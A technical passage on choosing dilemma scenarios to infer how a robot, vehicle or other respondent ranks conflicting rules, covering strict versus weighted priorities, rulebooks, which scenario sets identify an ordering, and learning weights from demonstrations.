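# Choosing dilemma scenarios that reveal how rules are ranked

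## Rules, dilemmas and what a choice between them reveals

A dilemma scenario is a situation, real, simulated or only described, in which a person or machine cannot keep all of its rules and has to choose which to break. Researchers studying automated driving, household robots and language models use such scenarios to work out how a respondent ranks rules, since a ranking affects behaviour only where the rules conflict. Like any experiment, the method can mislead through its design, because the answers depend on which dilemmas the experimenter poses as well as on the respondent's priorities.

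Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels along city pavements under four rules: touch no pedestrian (P), stay off the roadway (R), keep the goods undamaged (G) and arrive on time (T). Its makers rank the rules in that order, with P first and T last. An observer who does not know the ranking can infer it only by presenting the robot with situations and watching what it does. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. The robot is the respondent, the party whose priorities the observer is inferring. The respondent could instead be a person asked what the robot ought to do.

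### Violation profiles

A scenario offers the respondent two or more options. For each option, the observer lists which rules it violates and, where degrees matter, how badly. This list is the option's violation profile. If the rules are in the order P, R, G, T, with 0 for a kept rule and 1 for a violated one, a trip that is late but violates no other rule has the profile (0, 0, 0, 1).

How badly each option breaks a rule matters most when every option breaks it. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) suggests scoring a speed limit violation by how long the car stays above the limit, and a collision by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Braking then still counts as better when a car cannot avoid hitting someone, because a slower impact transfers less energy.

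In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, R becomes "always off the roadway" and T becomes "at the address at some moment before the deadline". A program checks each formula against the robot's whole trajectory, so one instant on the roadway violates R for the entire trip, while reaching the address at any moment before the deadline satisfies T.

How to grade a violation is a separate decision, and it can change which option is preferred. In *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for automated driving, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tried several gradings on pairs of driving videos that people had already compared. The preferred option changed in 69 pairs when they checked whether the car's centre point, rather than its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road.

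A profile also assumes that the outcome is known, but a robot on the pavement rarely knows it in advance. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) replaces each violation with a measure of risk, such as its expected or worst-case size, and counts only the part above a set threshold. A dilemma writer can avoid this complication by stating each option's outcome.

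### Strict and weighted priorities

Under a strict ordering, also called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, the highest-ranked rule on which two options differ decides between them. Write r(x) for the degree to which option x violates rule r. Then:

x beats y if r(x) < r(y), where r is the highest-ranked rule with r(x) ≠ r(y).

No lower-ranked rule can reverse the result. The delivery robot may not put one wheel on the roadway, even to avoid both a crushed parcel and an hour's delay.

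Under weighted priorities each rule has a positive weight w, and the respondent picks the option with the smallest weighted sum of violations:

w(P)·P(x) + w(R)·R(x) + w(G)·G(x) + w(T)·T(x).

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, gave a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot priorities of this sort. Keeping the rooms clean had weight 1, not talking over people 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and not injuring humans or letting them be injured 40,000. The robot receives a penalty equal to a rule's weight for every time step in which it suspends the rule. Ignoring the discount on later steps, suspending the rule against injury for one step therefore carries the same penalty as suspending the rule against damage for 200 steps.

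Weights and a strict ordering can produce identical choices. If the delivery robot's rules have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, each rule outweighs all the lower ones combined. Using the roadway carries a penalty of 4, while damaging the goods and arriving late carry a total penalty of 3. Chang and colleagues use powers of two to turn a ranking into a single score. This works because they count each rule as either broken or not. If each minute of lateness instead added 1, a five-minute delay would carry a penalty of 5, and the robot would take the roadway to avoid it, which the strict ordering would never allow.

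With wider gaps between the weights, it takes a larger gain on a low-priority rule to outweigh a violation of a high-priority one, but this can still happen. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, built a driving controller whose penalties run from 100 million for safety down to 1 for efficiency. They still call the result a bias rather than a strict priority for this reason.

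### Why ordinary behaviour says little

Here are three situations the delivery robot might meet, with two options in each.

| Situation | Option | P | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pavement | Stay on the pavement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Cut across the roadway | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Late start | Take the smooth route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | Take the cobbles | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blocked pavement | Go round by the roadway | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
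| | Wait for the barrier to open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On the clear pavement, one option breaks no rules. Any option that breaks a rule ranks below it, whichever rule comes first, so all 24 orderings and every set of positive weights predict that the robot stays where it is. The observer could watch ten thousand such trips without ruling out any of the orderings.

The late start is less obvious because the robot will break T whatever it does. Its choice is still uninformative, since the smooth route is at least as good on every rule and better on one. The definition of a dilemma therefore needs two conditions: every available option violates at least one rule, and no option is at least as good as the others on every rule. The blocked pavement is the only scenario that meets both.

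Researchers disagree about how often rules conflict in ordinary life. Kasenberg and Scheutz hold that conflicts between norms are more the rule than the exception, and Hajieghrary and colleagues call them routine in driving, where a car may have to cross a lane boundary to pass a stopped obstacle. Recorded traffic suggests that conflicts between some pairs of rules are rare. In *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024) counted violations in four large driving datasets. Between 0.04% and 1.76% of the recorded road users crossed a solid line, depending on the dataset, and at most 0.04% came too close to the side of a cyclist. These violation rates put an upper limit on how often the two rules conflicted, because a driver who had to choose between them would have broken one. Fewer than 2% of these road users can have faced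 that choice, and probably far fewer did.

Both sides can be right, because how often rules conflict depends on which rules are on the list. If the list includes comfort and punctuality, small conflicts occur all day, but they are mostly among minor rules and don't show how the serious ones are ranked. How an observer interprets an infraction also depends on the list. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that drivers in recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo often depart from speed limits. An observer whose list includes the speed limit but nothing about haste would see this as simple error, while one whose list also includes arriving on time would see a choice between two rules.

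Situations in which serious rules conflict are rare. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that most driving data contain little information about safety-critical events, which they estimate at about one in a million. They write about training and testing cars, but the same problem applies here, and someone who waits for P and R to conflict naturally may wait a very long time.

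The alternative is to construct scenarios in which the rules conflict. For *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues assembled 92 traffic scenarios that bring out trade-offs between 14 driving rules, with several ways for a car to drive through each. Across the 576 resulting drives, the car broke four rules on average, and it broke none in only about 4% of them.

### One dilemma, twelve orderings

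In the blocked pavement example, the two options differ on R and T but not on P and G, so under any strict ordering the higher-ranked of R and T determines the choice. If the robot waits, R ranks above T.

Swapping R and T sorts the 24 orderings into pairs, and exactly one ordering in each pair puts R above T, so 12 fit the answer. These 12 are the candidate set, the rankings still consistent with the answers so far. The set includes the true order P, R, G, T, but also R, T, G, P, under which the robot would knock down a pedestrian rather than be late. The answer therefore doesn't settle whether the robot puts pedestrians ahead of punctuality, which is the question most people would care about.

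If the robot uses weights, the same answer shows only that w(R) is larger than w(T), when each violation counts as 1. If violations are graded, it shows even less, only that this much time on the roadway was worse than this much delay. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that drove itself into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and they interpret this as comfort taking priority over staying on the correct side of the road. That is alarming if the car ranks its rules strictly, because it would then put passengers' comfort above the rule in every case where the two conflict. But one observation can't rule out that the car uses weights, in which case its choice may mean only that a brief excursion counted as less bad than a heavy splash.

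### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy developed the rulebook, a format used in automated driving for ranking rules. Each rule is a function that assigns every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. The rulebook ranks the rules by priority, though the ranking may be incomplete. One rule can rank above another, tie with it, or be unranked relative to it. Wongpiromsarn gives an example of each: avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly, staying within the drivable area ties with respecting the lane direction, and the safety of property is unranked relative to the safety of animals.

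The comparison between two outcomes then runs:

x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some higher-ranked rule r′ has r′(x) < r′(y).

For every rule on which x does worse, it must do better on a higher rule. When the ranking is complete and has no ties, this condition reduces to the strict ordering above.

Censi and colleagues give the example of a car with an obstacle in its lane. The car can stop behind the obstacle, squeeze past within the lane, or swing out across the lane boundary. Getting past ranks above both lane-keeping and clearance from the obstacle, which are not ranked against each other. The rulebook therefore puts stopping last and leaves the other two options undecided. The car would squeeze past if lane-keeping ranked above clearance, and swing out if clearance ranked higher. This is a dilemma in the sense used here, and watching a driver settle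 it would show which of the two rules that driver ranks higher.

Both Wongpiromsarn and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describe weighted sums as the case in which all rules share one rank. This is right only if the designer first merges the tied rules into one by adding up their weighted scores. Otherwise, the comparison formula cannot rank an option that is worse on one tied rule against an option that is worse on the other. Ranked systems also differ in how they compare options. In Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, the comparison stops at the highest-ranked rules that the options violate. If two trips of the delivery robot break R equally badly and one of them also ruins the parcel, that method counts them as equal, while a strict ordering does not.

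Gaps in a ranking can leave choices undecided. The experts' rulebook that Helou and colleagues tested left 118 of 1,682 pairs of drives undecided, mostly because it did not rank clearance on the car's left against clearance on its right. Yet for one of these pairs, 11 of 14 annotators preferred the same drive. Gaps also add to the number of possible rankings to search. The delivery robot's rules have 24 possible rankings, or 75 if ties are allowed and 355 if unranked pairs are allowed as well. With both allowed, the 19 rules in *ScenicRules* have more than 10^35.

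### Three questions of design

Some researchers learn weights from demonstrated behaviour. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) takes this approach, but closes by suggesting that an agent might pose new moral dilemmas to learn another's values. Anyone who follows that suggestion must make three decisions.

The first is which scenarios to include. If no scenario sets P against another rule, the observer will never learn where P ranks, however many answers they collect.

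The order of the questions can determine whether a third is needed. Suppose the observer first sets R against G and then G against T. The delivery robot favours R and then G, so R must rank above T and no third question is needed. If the observer had started with R against T and then set G against T, the robot would again have favoured R and then G, but the observer would still not know whether R ranks above G.

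The last decision is how often each kind of conflict should occur, and it is easy to make by accident. A simulator of city streets may produce a hundred blocked pavements for every pedestrian in danger. Language models that write scenarios also produce some topics more often than others, and *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that these topics differ between models. If an observer pools all the answers into a single score per rule, the scores may reflect how often the generator produced each conflict as much as how the robot ranks the rules.

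## Which scenario sets recover a strict ordering

The blocked-pavement scenario halved the robot's 24 possible orderings because its two options differed on only two rules, R and T. In most scenarios, the options differ on more than two. This section first covers what an observer can infer from a single answer, then which sets of scenarios are enough to determine the whole ordering. The initial assumptions are that every scenario has two options, each option either keeps or breaks each rule, and the respondent makes no mistakes.

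### What one answer shows

Rules that both options break, or that both keep, cannot affect the choice, so the observer can cross them out. Let A be the remaining rules that the chosen option breaks, and B the remaining rules that the rejected option breaks. Under a strict ordering the highest-ranked rule in A and B together decides, and it decides against the option that breaks it. That rule must therefore lie in B:

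some rule in B ranks above every rule in A.

The observer does not learn which rule in B determined the choice, how the other rules in B compare with those in A, or how the rules within A rank among themselves.

The robot's choice reveals more about the ordering when it takes the option that breaks more rules. Suppose the robot is carrying ice cream when it meets the barrier. If it waits, the ice cream melts and the delivery is late (G and T); if it goes round, it breaks R. It waits, so R ranks above both G and T, and 8 of the 24 orderings remain. Suppose instead that it can push through a crowd, touching people and crushing a cake (P and G), or go round by the roadway (R). It goes round. The observer learns only that at least one of P and G ranks above R, which leaves 16 orderings, including G, R, T, P, which puts pedestrians last.

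Linguists call this kind of statement an elementary ranking condition, and Prince analyzes such conditions in *Entailed Ranking Arguments*. Linguists need them because Optimality Theory, an account of grammar from the 1990s, describes each language as a strict ordering of constraints that all languages share. Much of what follows has a counterpart in that theory.

### Every pair needs its own scenario

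Suppose the observer has to write all the scenarios before seeing any answers. Then:

a fixed set of scenarios identifies every strict ordering if and only if it contains a one-against-one scenario for every pair of rules.

Such a set is sufficient because each answer settles which of two rules ranks higher. The rule that outranks all the others comes first, the rule that outranks all but one of the others comes second, and so on.

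The set must include a one-against-one scenario for every pair of rules. Suppose it lacks one for rules a and b, and consider two orderings that rank the other rules identically and put a and b last, one with a above b and the other with b above a. If a scenario's options differ on any of the other rules, the highest-ranked rule on which they differ decides, so both orderings predict the same choice. If the options differ only on a or only on b, or if one option breaks both and the other neither, one option is better under any ranking, so the predictions again agree. The predictions differ only when one option breaks a and the other breaks b, and the set has no such scenario, so no answer can distinguish the two orderings.

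More complicated dilemmas alone can't recover the full ranking. Four rules can conflict in 25 ways, ignoring any rules on which the options agree, and six of these set one rule against one other. An observer who posed only the other 19 would always be left with two possible rankings, which differ only in the order of the two lowest rules.

Testing every pair of n rules takes n(n−1)/2 scenarios, which is 6 for the delivery robot's four rules and 171 for the 19 rules of *ScenicRules*. Checking a proposed ordering takes only n−1 scenarios, one for each pair of neighboring rules. If the robot's makers publish the order P, R, G, T, the observer can test P against R, R against G, and G against T. If the robot protects the higher rule each time, the order of the other three pairs follows.

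Two scenarios cannot recover a strict ordering of four rules, however complicated they are. Swapping two neighbouring rules in the ordering changes the answer to a scenario only if those two are the highest-ranked rules on which its options differ. Each scenario can therefore rule out at most one of the three possible swaps.

If the makers' claim is false, however, the shorter set's three answers may leave as many as five orderings possible. They also cannot reveal a respondent that has no ordering, because each of the eight possible combinations of answers fits at least one ordering. Riggle proves in *The Complexity of Ranking Hypotheses in Optimality Theory* that neighbouring pairs have this property for a ranking of any length, and that no larger set has it. The full set of six scenarios has 64 possible combinations of answers, of which only 24 fit an ordering, so it would detect a respondent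 that answered by coin toss in 40 cases out of 64.

### What a missing pair leaves open

The table gives a one-against-one scenario for each pair of the robot's rules. The last column shows the candidate set if the observer omits that scenario and poses only the other five.

| Pair | One option | Other option | Orderings left without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, R | Brush against a pedestrian | Swing out on to the roadway | P, R, G, T or R, P, G, T |
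| P, G | Brush against a pedestrian | Scrape the parcel along a wall | P, R, G, T |
| P, T | Brush against a pedestrian | Wait for the person to move, and be late | P, R, G, T |
| R, G | Go round by the roadway | Rattle over the cobbles | P, R, G, T or P, G, R, T |
| R, T | Go round by the roadway | Wait for the barrier to open | P, R, G, T |
| G, T | Rattle over the cobbles | Take the long smooth route, and be late | P, R, G, T or P, R, T, G |

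Three of the omissions do no harm. Without P against T, for instance, the observer can still infer that P ranks above T, because P ranks above R and R above T. An omission does harm when the two rules are neighbours in the true order, and an observer who does not know the order cannot tell which pairs those are. Any given pair is adjacent in 2/n of all orderings, which is half of them for four rules and about a tenth for 19. A designer who leaves out one pair therefore risks failing to recover the full order, though the risk shrinks as the number of rules grows.

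A scenario involving several rules can sometimes fill the gap. If no scenario sets only R against G, the ice cream at the barrier still shows that R ranks above G, because the extra rule, the one against lateness, ranks below both. If the robot's order were P, T, R, G, lateness would have decided its choice and the observer would have learned nothing about R and G. Some pairs may be impossible to set against each other in a given world, and then the gap remains.

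### Ties and longer lists of options

If two rules can share a rank and the respondent may answer "no preference", the theorem still holds. Each one-against-one scenario shows either that one rule ranks higher or that the two are level, and the set must still include every pair. Answers are harder to interpret when the respondent has to choose, because a robot that ranks R and G equally must still pick one, and a single pick looks just like a strict preference.

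A lower rule can reveal a tie between R and G. The observer poses the conflict twice, adding lateness first to the option that damages the goods and then to the option that uses the roadway. A robot that ranks R strictly above G avoids the roadway both times. If R and G are tied, the robot chooses whichever option avoids lateness, so it takes the roadway the first time and damages the goods the second. The test also distinguishes a tie from a gap in the rulebook. If the rulebook leaves R and G unranked, both choices remain undecided even with the added lateness. The test requires a rule already known to rank below both, so it can't detect a tie at the bottom of the ranking.

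Offering more options helps most when the respondent ranks them. Suppose a scenario has four options, each of which breaks exactly one of the robot's rules. If the robot picks the late arrival, the observer learns that T comes last, but six orderings remain possible. If the robot ranks all four options from least to most bad, the observer learns the complete ordering from one question. The four options contain all six one-against-one comparisons, but a pick settles only the three that involve the chosen option. The necessity argument still applies to both picks and rankings: for every pair of rules, some scenario must include two options that differ one-against-one on that pair. For rankings, this condition is also sufficient. With three options per scenario, 57 scenarios can cover all 171 pairs in a 19-rule list.

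This efficiency depends on the comparison between two options staying the same when other options are added. Under a strict ordering it does, by definition. Prince points out in *The pursuit of theory* that this follows from the theory's premises, isn't true of choice in general, and doesn't hold in at least one modified version of Optimality Theory. Whether human respondents behave this way is an empirical question.

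### Learning from scenarios that nobody designed

Often the observer has to work with answers to scenarios that someone else wrote. Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, studied this problem for take-the-best, a psychological model. In its standard example, a person judges which of two German cities is larger by going through a list of cues and stopping at the first one on which the cities differ. One such cue is whether the city has a top-division football team. Learning the order of the cues is the same problem as learning the order of the rules.

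If some ordering fits all the answers, a simple procedure finds one. It picks a rule that no chosen option breaks while the rejected option keeps it, puts that rule first, discards every scenario in which the options differ on it, and repeats with the remaining rules and scenarios. Schmitt and Martignon prove that this always produces an ordering that fits, though other orderings may fit too.

The discarding step matters. Take-the-best orders its cues by validity, the share of correct verdicts among all the pairs on which a cue differs. For rules this is a win rate, one of the pooled scores mentioned earlier, and Schmitt and Martignon give four comparisons for which it fails. Translated into the first three of the robot's rules, they are:

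| Rejected option breaks | Chosen option breaks |
|---|---|
| P and R | P and G |
| P and G | R and G |
| P and G | R |
| R and G | nothing |

The order P, R, G fits every choice, but the win rates don't reproduce it. P wins 2 times out of 2, G wins 2 out of 3 and R wins 2 out of 4, which puts G above R. This contradicts the first row, the only scenario in which R and G conflict alone. Both of R's losses were to P, so they are not evidence of how R ranks against G. The procedure avoids this error because, once it has placed P, it discards the two scenarios that R lost.

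When no ordering fits every answer, the natural aim is to find the one that contradicts the fewest answers. Schmitt and Martignon show that finding it is NP-complete, even if no option breaks more than one rule, so no fast method exists for all cases unless P = NP. This hardly matters for a short list, since a program can try all 24 orderings of four rules.

They also find that the number of randomly drawn examples a learner needs grows only in proportion to the number of rules. It grows more slowly than the n(n−1)/2 scenarios the theorem requires because a random sample is meant to predict most further choices, which it can do without fixing the ordering. In the robot's case, an ordering that mispredicts more than a tenth of a generator's scenarios has about a 0.2% chance of fitting 59 random answers. There are 23 rival orderings, so the chance that any ordering that inaccurate fits all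 59 is below 5%. But if P and R fall on opposite sides in only 1% of the generator's scenarios, an ordering that swaps them mispredicts only 1% of choices and may well fit every answer, whereas six designed scenarios would have excluded it.

Dombi, Imreh and Vincze (2007) proved in *Learning lexicographic orders* that an observer who can choose each question after seeing the previous answer needs even fewer, about log₂(n!). *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations*, by Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, extends the analysis to rankings that depend on circumstances. Its example is a shopper who cares more about colour than about the disc drive when buying a laptop, and the reverse when buying a desktop. Likewise, the robot might put the goods before punctuality on the pavement, but reverse that order on the roadway, which it ought to leave quickly.

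For such a respondent, rules that both options break can affect the choice. The number of questions needed grows roughly as 2ⁿ, even with the best choice of questions. Four rules have 576 rankings of this kind. By the same argument as before, a fixed set must contain a one-against-one scenario for each pair of rules under each of the four combinations of the other two being kept or broken, which makes 24 scenarios instead of 6. A designer who always keeps the other rules intact will not notice that the ranking depends on them.

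All these results assume a record of the options the respondent rejected. In *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) learn only from a list of chosen items, such as a company's past sales. They have to assume that people choose an item more often the higher they rank it. That would be a strong assumption for dilemmas, since an option may be chosen often only because the scenarios offer it often.

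### Constraint rankings in linguistics

A child learning a language faces a version of the observer's problem. In Optimality Theory, constraints conflict constantly, and speakers use the form that does best under their language's ranking. The child hears that form and can work out the alternatives it beat. *Learnability in Optimality Theory* (Tesar and Smolensky, 2000) gives the example of a word whose underlying form is vowel, consonant, vowel, consonant. In one possible language, the speaker adds a consonant at the front and drops the final one, breaking a constraint against adding and a constraint against dropping. Leaving the word unchanged would break two others, that syllables should begin with a consonant and that they should not end with one. The learner can infer that at least one of these syllable constraints outranks both the constraint against adding and the constraint against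 dropping, but not which one.

Their learning method, constraint demotion, starts with all constraints ranked equally. When the current ranking fails to favour the winner over a loser, the learner moves the constraints that count against the winner to just below the highest constraint that counts against the loser. Every constraint that counts against the winner must end up below at least one that counts against the loser, so the learner can move them down without guessing. If it moved constraints up instead, it would have to choose which of the loser's violations mattered.

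If all constraints start out tied, the learner needs at most n(n−1)/2 informative comparisons. For ten constraints that is 45, even though there are more than 3.6 million possible rankings. The formula is the same as in the theorem, but here it gives the maximum number of corrections. The learner ends with a ranking that fits its data, though some constraints may still be tied because nothing in the data required ranking one above another. The guarantee also assumes that the true ranking has no ties.

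Several ambiguous answers can together settle what none of them settles alone. Suppose three scenarios, each involving several rules, show that P or R outranks T, that P or G outranks R, and that R or T outranks G. P must then rank first, because each of the other three rules is outranked by another. Prince's rules for combining conditions make such inferences mechanical and also identify sets of answers that no ordering fits. *Ranking and necessity* (Brasoveanu and Prince, 2011) turns them into an algorithm that computes exactly which ranking conditions a body of data requires. Dilemma designers can use it to report what a scenario set has left open.

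Prince also gives a warning that applies to anyone who writes scenarios about two rules at a time. Linguists often argue for a ranking from two constraints and two forms, and leave out other constraints on which the forms differ. Suppose a writer labels a dilemma "roadway against goods" without noticing that the roadway option also sends the robot into a pedestrian on a crossing. The robot damages the goods, and the writer records that R outranks G. The answer shows only that P or R outranks G, and the robot's true order might be P, G, R, T. Recording that R outranks G removes that order from the candidate set, and further correct answers cannot restore it. Overlooking a rule that the chosen option breaks is less serious. A writer who forgot that waiting at the barrier also made the ice cream late would still correctly conclude that R outranks G, but would miss that R outranks T as well.

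## Which scenario sets recover weights and separate them from a strict ordering

The six one-against-one scenarios identify the robot's ordering only if it has a strict one. A robot that weighs its rules against each other can give the same six answers as a strictly ordered robot, yet choose differently between one serious violation and several minor ones. The observer therefore needs scenarios that measure weights, and scenarios in which weights and a strict ordering lead to different choices.

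### What an answer shows about weights

Suppose the robot picks option x over option y. If it uses weights, x has the smaller weighted sum of violations, so:

w(P)·[P(y) − P(x)] + w(R)·[R(y) − R(x)] + w(G)·[G(y) − G(x)] + w(T)·[T(y) − T(x)] > 0.

The observer knows the differences in brackets from the violation profiles, so only the weights are unknown. With two rules, each possible pair of weights is a point on a graph. The pairs that make x and y equal lie on a straight line through the origin, and the answer shows which side of that line the true weights are on. With three rules the line becomes a plane, and with four it becomes the higher-dimensional equivalent, still usually called a plane. Each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a plane, and the candidate set is whatever remains after all the answers.

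Every plane passes through the origin, so the overall scale of the weights can't be inferred from the answers. A robot with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 makes the same choice in every scenario as one with weights 80, 40, 20 and 10. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore require the weights they infer to sum to one, since rescaling them doesn't change any choice.

A finite number of choices also cannot narrow the candidate set to a single set of ratios. If the true weights lie strictly on the correct side of every plane, nearby weights with different ratios do too. Only answers of "no preference" can fix the ratios, because each one places the weights exactly on a plane. Three such answers, on suitably different planes, would fix all the ratios between four weights.

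When rules can only be kept or broken, there is also a limit to how small the region can become. Four rules allow 25 possible conflicts, each of which defines a plane, and these planes divide the possible weights into 336 regions. Weights in the same region predict the same choice in every yes-or-no scenario.

### Weights that pass for a strict ordering

A one-against-one scenario with yes-or-no violations compares one weight with another, so the six such scenarios reveal only the order of the weights, not their sizes. For P, R, G and T, weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 both give the same six answers as the strict ordering P, R, G, T.

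An observer who knows the order of the weights can settle 19 of the 25 conflicts. The table lists the other six, with the total penalty for each option. In all six, a strict ordering picks the option in the second column.

| One option breaks | The other option breaks | Penalties under 8, 4, 2, 1 | Penalties under 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | R and G | 8 against 6 | 4 against 5 |
| P | R and T | 8 against 5 | 4 against 4 |
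| P | G and T | 8 against 3 | 4 against 3 |
| P | R, G and T | 8 against 7 | 4 against 6 |
| R | G and T | 4 against 3 | 3 against 3 |
| P and T | R and G | 9 against 6 | 5 against 5 |

The first row separates a robot that uses weights from one that uses a strict ordering. The robot can either squeeze past a pedestrian, touching them, or bump down onto the roadway and crack the eggs it is carrying. A robot that ranks P first breaks the eggs. A robot with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 touches the pedestrian, because that carries a penalty of 4 and the alternative carries a penalty of 5. In the one-against-one scenarios, the weighted robot put pedestrians above the roadway and above the goods, but here it doesn't put them above the two together, so no strict ordering fits all its answers.

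The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 agree with the strict ordering in every row, and no other yes-or-no scenario can separate them from it. Yee (2006) gives the general condition in *Inferring Noncompensatory Choice Heuristics*, a thesis on how consumers choose products. Weights reproduce a strict ordering if each is larger than the sum of the weights below it.

The condition also gives a short test. The observer sets each rule against all the lower ones at once: P against R, G and T, then R against G and T, then G against T. If the robot protects the higher rule all three times, it has either the strict ordering or weights that produce the same choices in every yes-or-no scenario. The test takes n−1 scenarios for n rules, the same number as checking neighbouring pairs, but a robot with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 would pass the neighbouring-pair checks and fail this test. If the robot touches the pedestrian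 to save R, G and T, either P ranks below one of them or their combined weight exceeds P's, and the observer needs the one-against-one scenarios to find out which.

Graded violations make imitation harder, but not impossible. Suppose each rule has a violation score from 0 to 9, in whole numbers, and the weights are 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. The weighted sum is then a four-digit number whose digits are the four scores. Comparing two such numbers means finding the first digit on which they differ, which is exactly what a strict ordering does. In general, if scores run from 0 to m, weights that grow by a factor of m + 1 at each step can't be told apart from a strict ordering. The most that k lower rules can contribute is

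m·[1 + (m+1) + … + (m+1)^(k−1)] = (m+1)^k − 1,

which is always one less than the penalty for a single degree of violation on the rule above them. With yes-or-no violations m is 1, and the factor is 2.

This protection disappears if violations vary continuously. Suppose a second on the roadway has a penalty of 1,000 and a minute's delay has a penalty of 1. A robot with these weights accepts a hundredth of a second on the roadway (penalty 10) to avoid eleven minutes' delay (penalty 11). A robot that strictly ranks staying off the roadway above avoiding delay never would. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) show in *Lexicographic Descent* that a weighted sum recovers a strict ordering only in the limit, as the ratio of each rule's weight to the weight of the rule above it approaches zero. How far apart the weights must be depends on the two options being compared, and in general no fixed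 weights work for every pair.

If the robot sacrifices a higher rule for a lower one even once, that refutes a strict ordering, but no finite number of refusals to do so can refute weights, because steep enough weights would explain them all. Refusals do set a lower limit on how much more the higher rule weighs. If the robot accepts an hour's delay to avoid one second on the roadway, a second on the roadway outweighs at least an hour of delay. For most purposes that may be all the observer needs, since a robot whose limit is far longer than any delay it will ever meet behaves as if its ordering were strict.

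An observer might instead fit both models to the same answers and see which fits better. Unrestricted weights will always fit at least as well, because on yes-or-no violations they include every strict ordering as a special case. Yee therefore caps the weights so that none is more than q times any other. In simulations with 16 product features, Yee generated 1,000 artificial consumers at each of six settings, from equal weights to a largest weight 65,536 times the smallest. Each consumer ranked 32 products with some random error. Weights capped at a ratio of 2 predicted better when the true weights were nearly equal, and a strict ordering predicted better when they differed greatly. With a cap of 4, the two models predicted equally well when the true weights differed moderately, and Yee took that as a reasonable dividing line.

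What we can conclude when the strict model beats the capped one depends on the number of rules. With four rules, weights that imitate a strict ordering must have a largest weight more than 4 times the smallest. If T has weight 1, G must exceed 1, R must exceed 2 and P must exceed 4. A cap of 4 excludes all such weights, along with some that cannot imitate a strict ordering, such as 10, 9, 8 and 1. With 16 features, imitation requires a ratio above 16,384, so consumers whose weights have ratios of 100 or 1,000 exceed Yee's cap but cannot fully imitate a strict ordering. If the strict model beats the capped one for such a person, it may show only that their weights are very unequal.

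### Recovering weights from a small grid

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried to recover weights from behaviour in a three-by-three grid small enough to analyse completely. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. Its two norms are to be in the top-left "good cell" at all times and never to be in the "bad cell", which lies directly between the starting corner and the good cell. Each move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise takes the agent in one of the other three directions.

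The agent's route depends on the ratio of the bad cell's weight to the good cell's. Below about 1.82, it goes straight up through the bad cell. Between 1.82 and 9.5, it goes round through the centre, where a slip can still carry it into the bad cell. Between 9.5 and 14, it keeps to the right-hand edge, which is longer but safer. Above 14, it no longer heads for the good cell, because it could slip down from there into the bad one, and that risk outweighs the benefit of being there. The chance of that slip is about 1 in 15 at every step if all slips are equally likely.

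Their algorithm infers the weights from the route. It treats every action the demonstrator took in a given situation as equally acceptable. For a trial set of weights, it calculates the expected violation cost of each action and converts these costs into probabilities, giving lower-cost actions higher probabilities. It then measures the mismatch between these probabilities and the observed actions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, rescales them to sum to one, and repeats the process for up to 10,000 rounds. Each test used ten demonstrations of ten steps each. The algorithm also had to consider two decoy norms that the demonstrator did not hold: to avoid the good cell and to stay in the bad one.

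| Actual weights (good cell, bad cell) | Actual ratio | Ratios that give the same route | Recovered weights | Recovered ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 1 | below 1.82 | 0.668, 0.332 | 0.5 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 3 | 1.82 to 9.5 | 0.324, 0.673 | 2.1 |
| 0.08, 0.92 | 11.5 | 9.5 to 14 | 0.082, 0.898 | 11.0 |
| 0.06, 0.94 | 15.7 | above 14 | 0, 0.934 | none |

In the first three cases, the recovered weights fall in the right range and reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, but they can still be far from the demonstrator's actual weights. In the first case, the demonstrator weighted both violations equally, while the algorithm gave the bad cell half the weight of the other violation. No algorithm could have corrected this from the same demonstrations, because every ratio below 1.82 produces the same route. The third estimate is the closest, and its range is also the narrowest.

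The algorithm did worse in the last case, where it gave no weight to the good cell, gave a weight of 0.066 to the decoy norm of avoiding that cell, and predicted the wrong action in some cells. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect the cause is a setting that controls how strongly the predicted probabilities favour lower-cost actions. But a demonstrator that never goes near the good cell also gives little evidence about whether it values the cell slightly, is indifferent to it or dislikes it.

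A single grid thus has three boundaries, which place a ratio in one of four ranges. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that more varied demonstrations allow more accurate weights. A grid with a longer detour would have its boundaries at other ratios, so an observer who can choose the layout can put a boundary where it is most useful for dividing the candidate set.

### Detours that bisect a ratio

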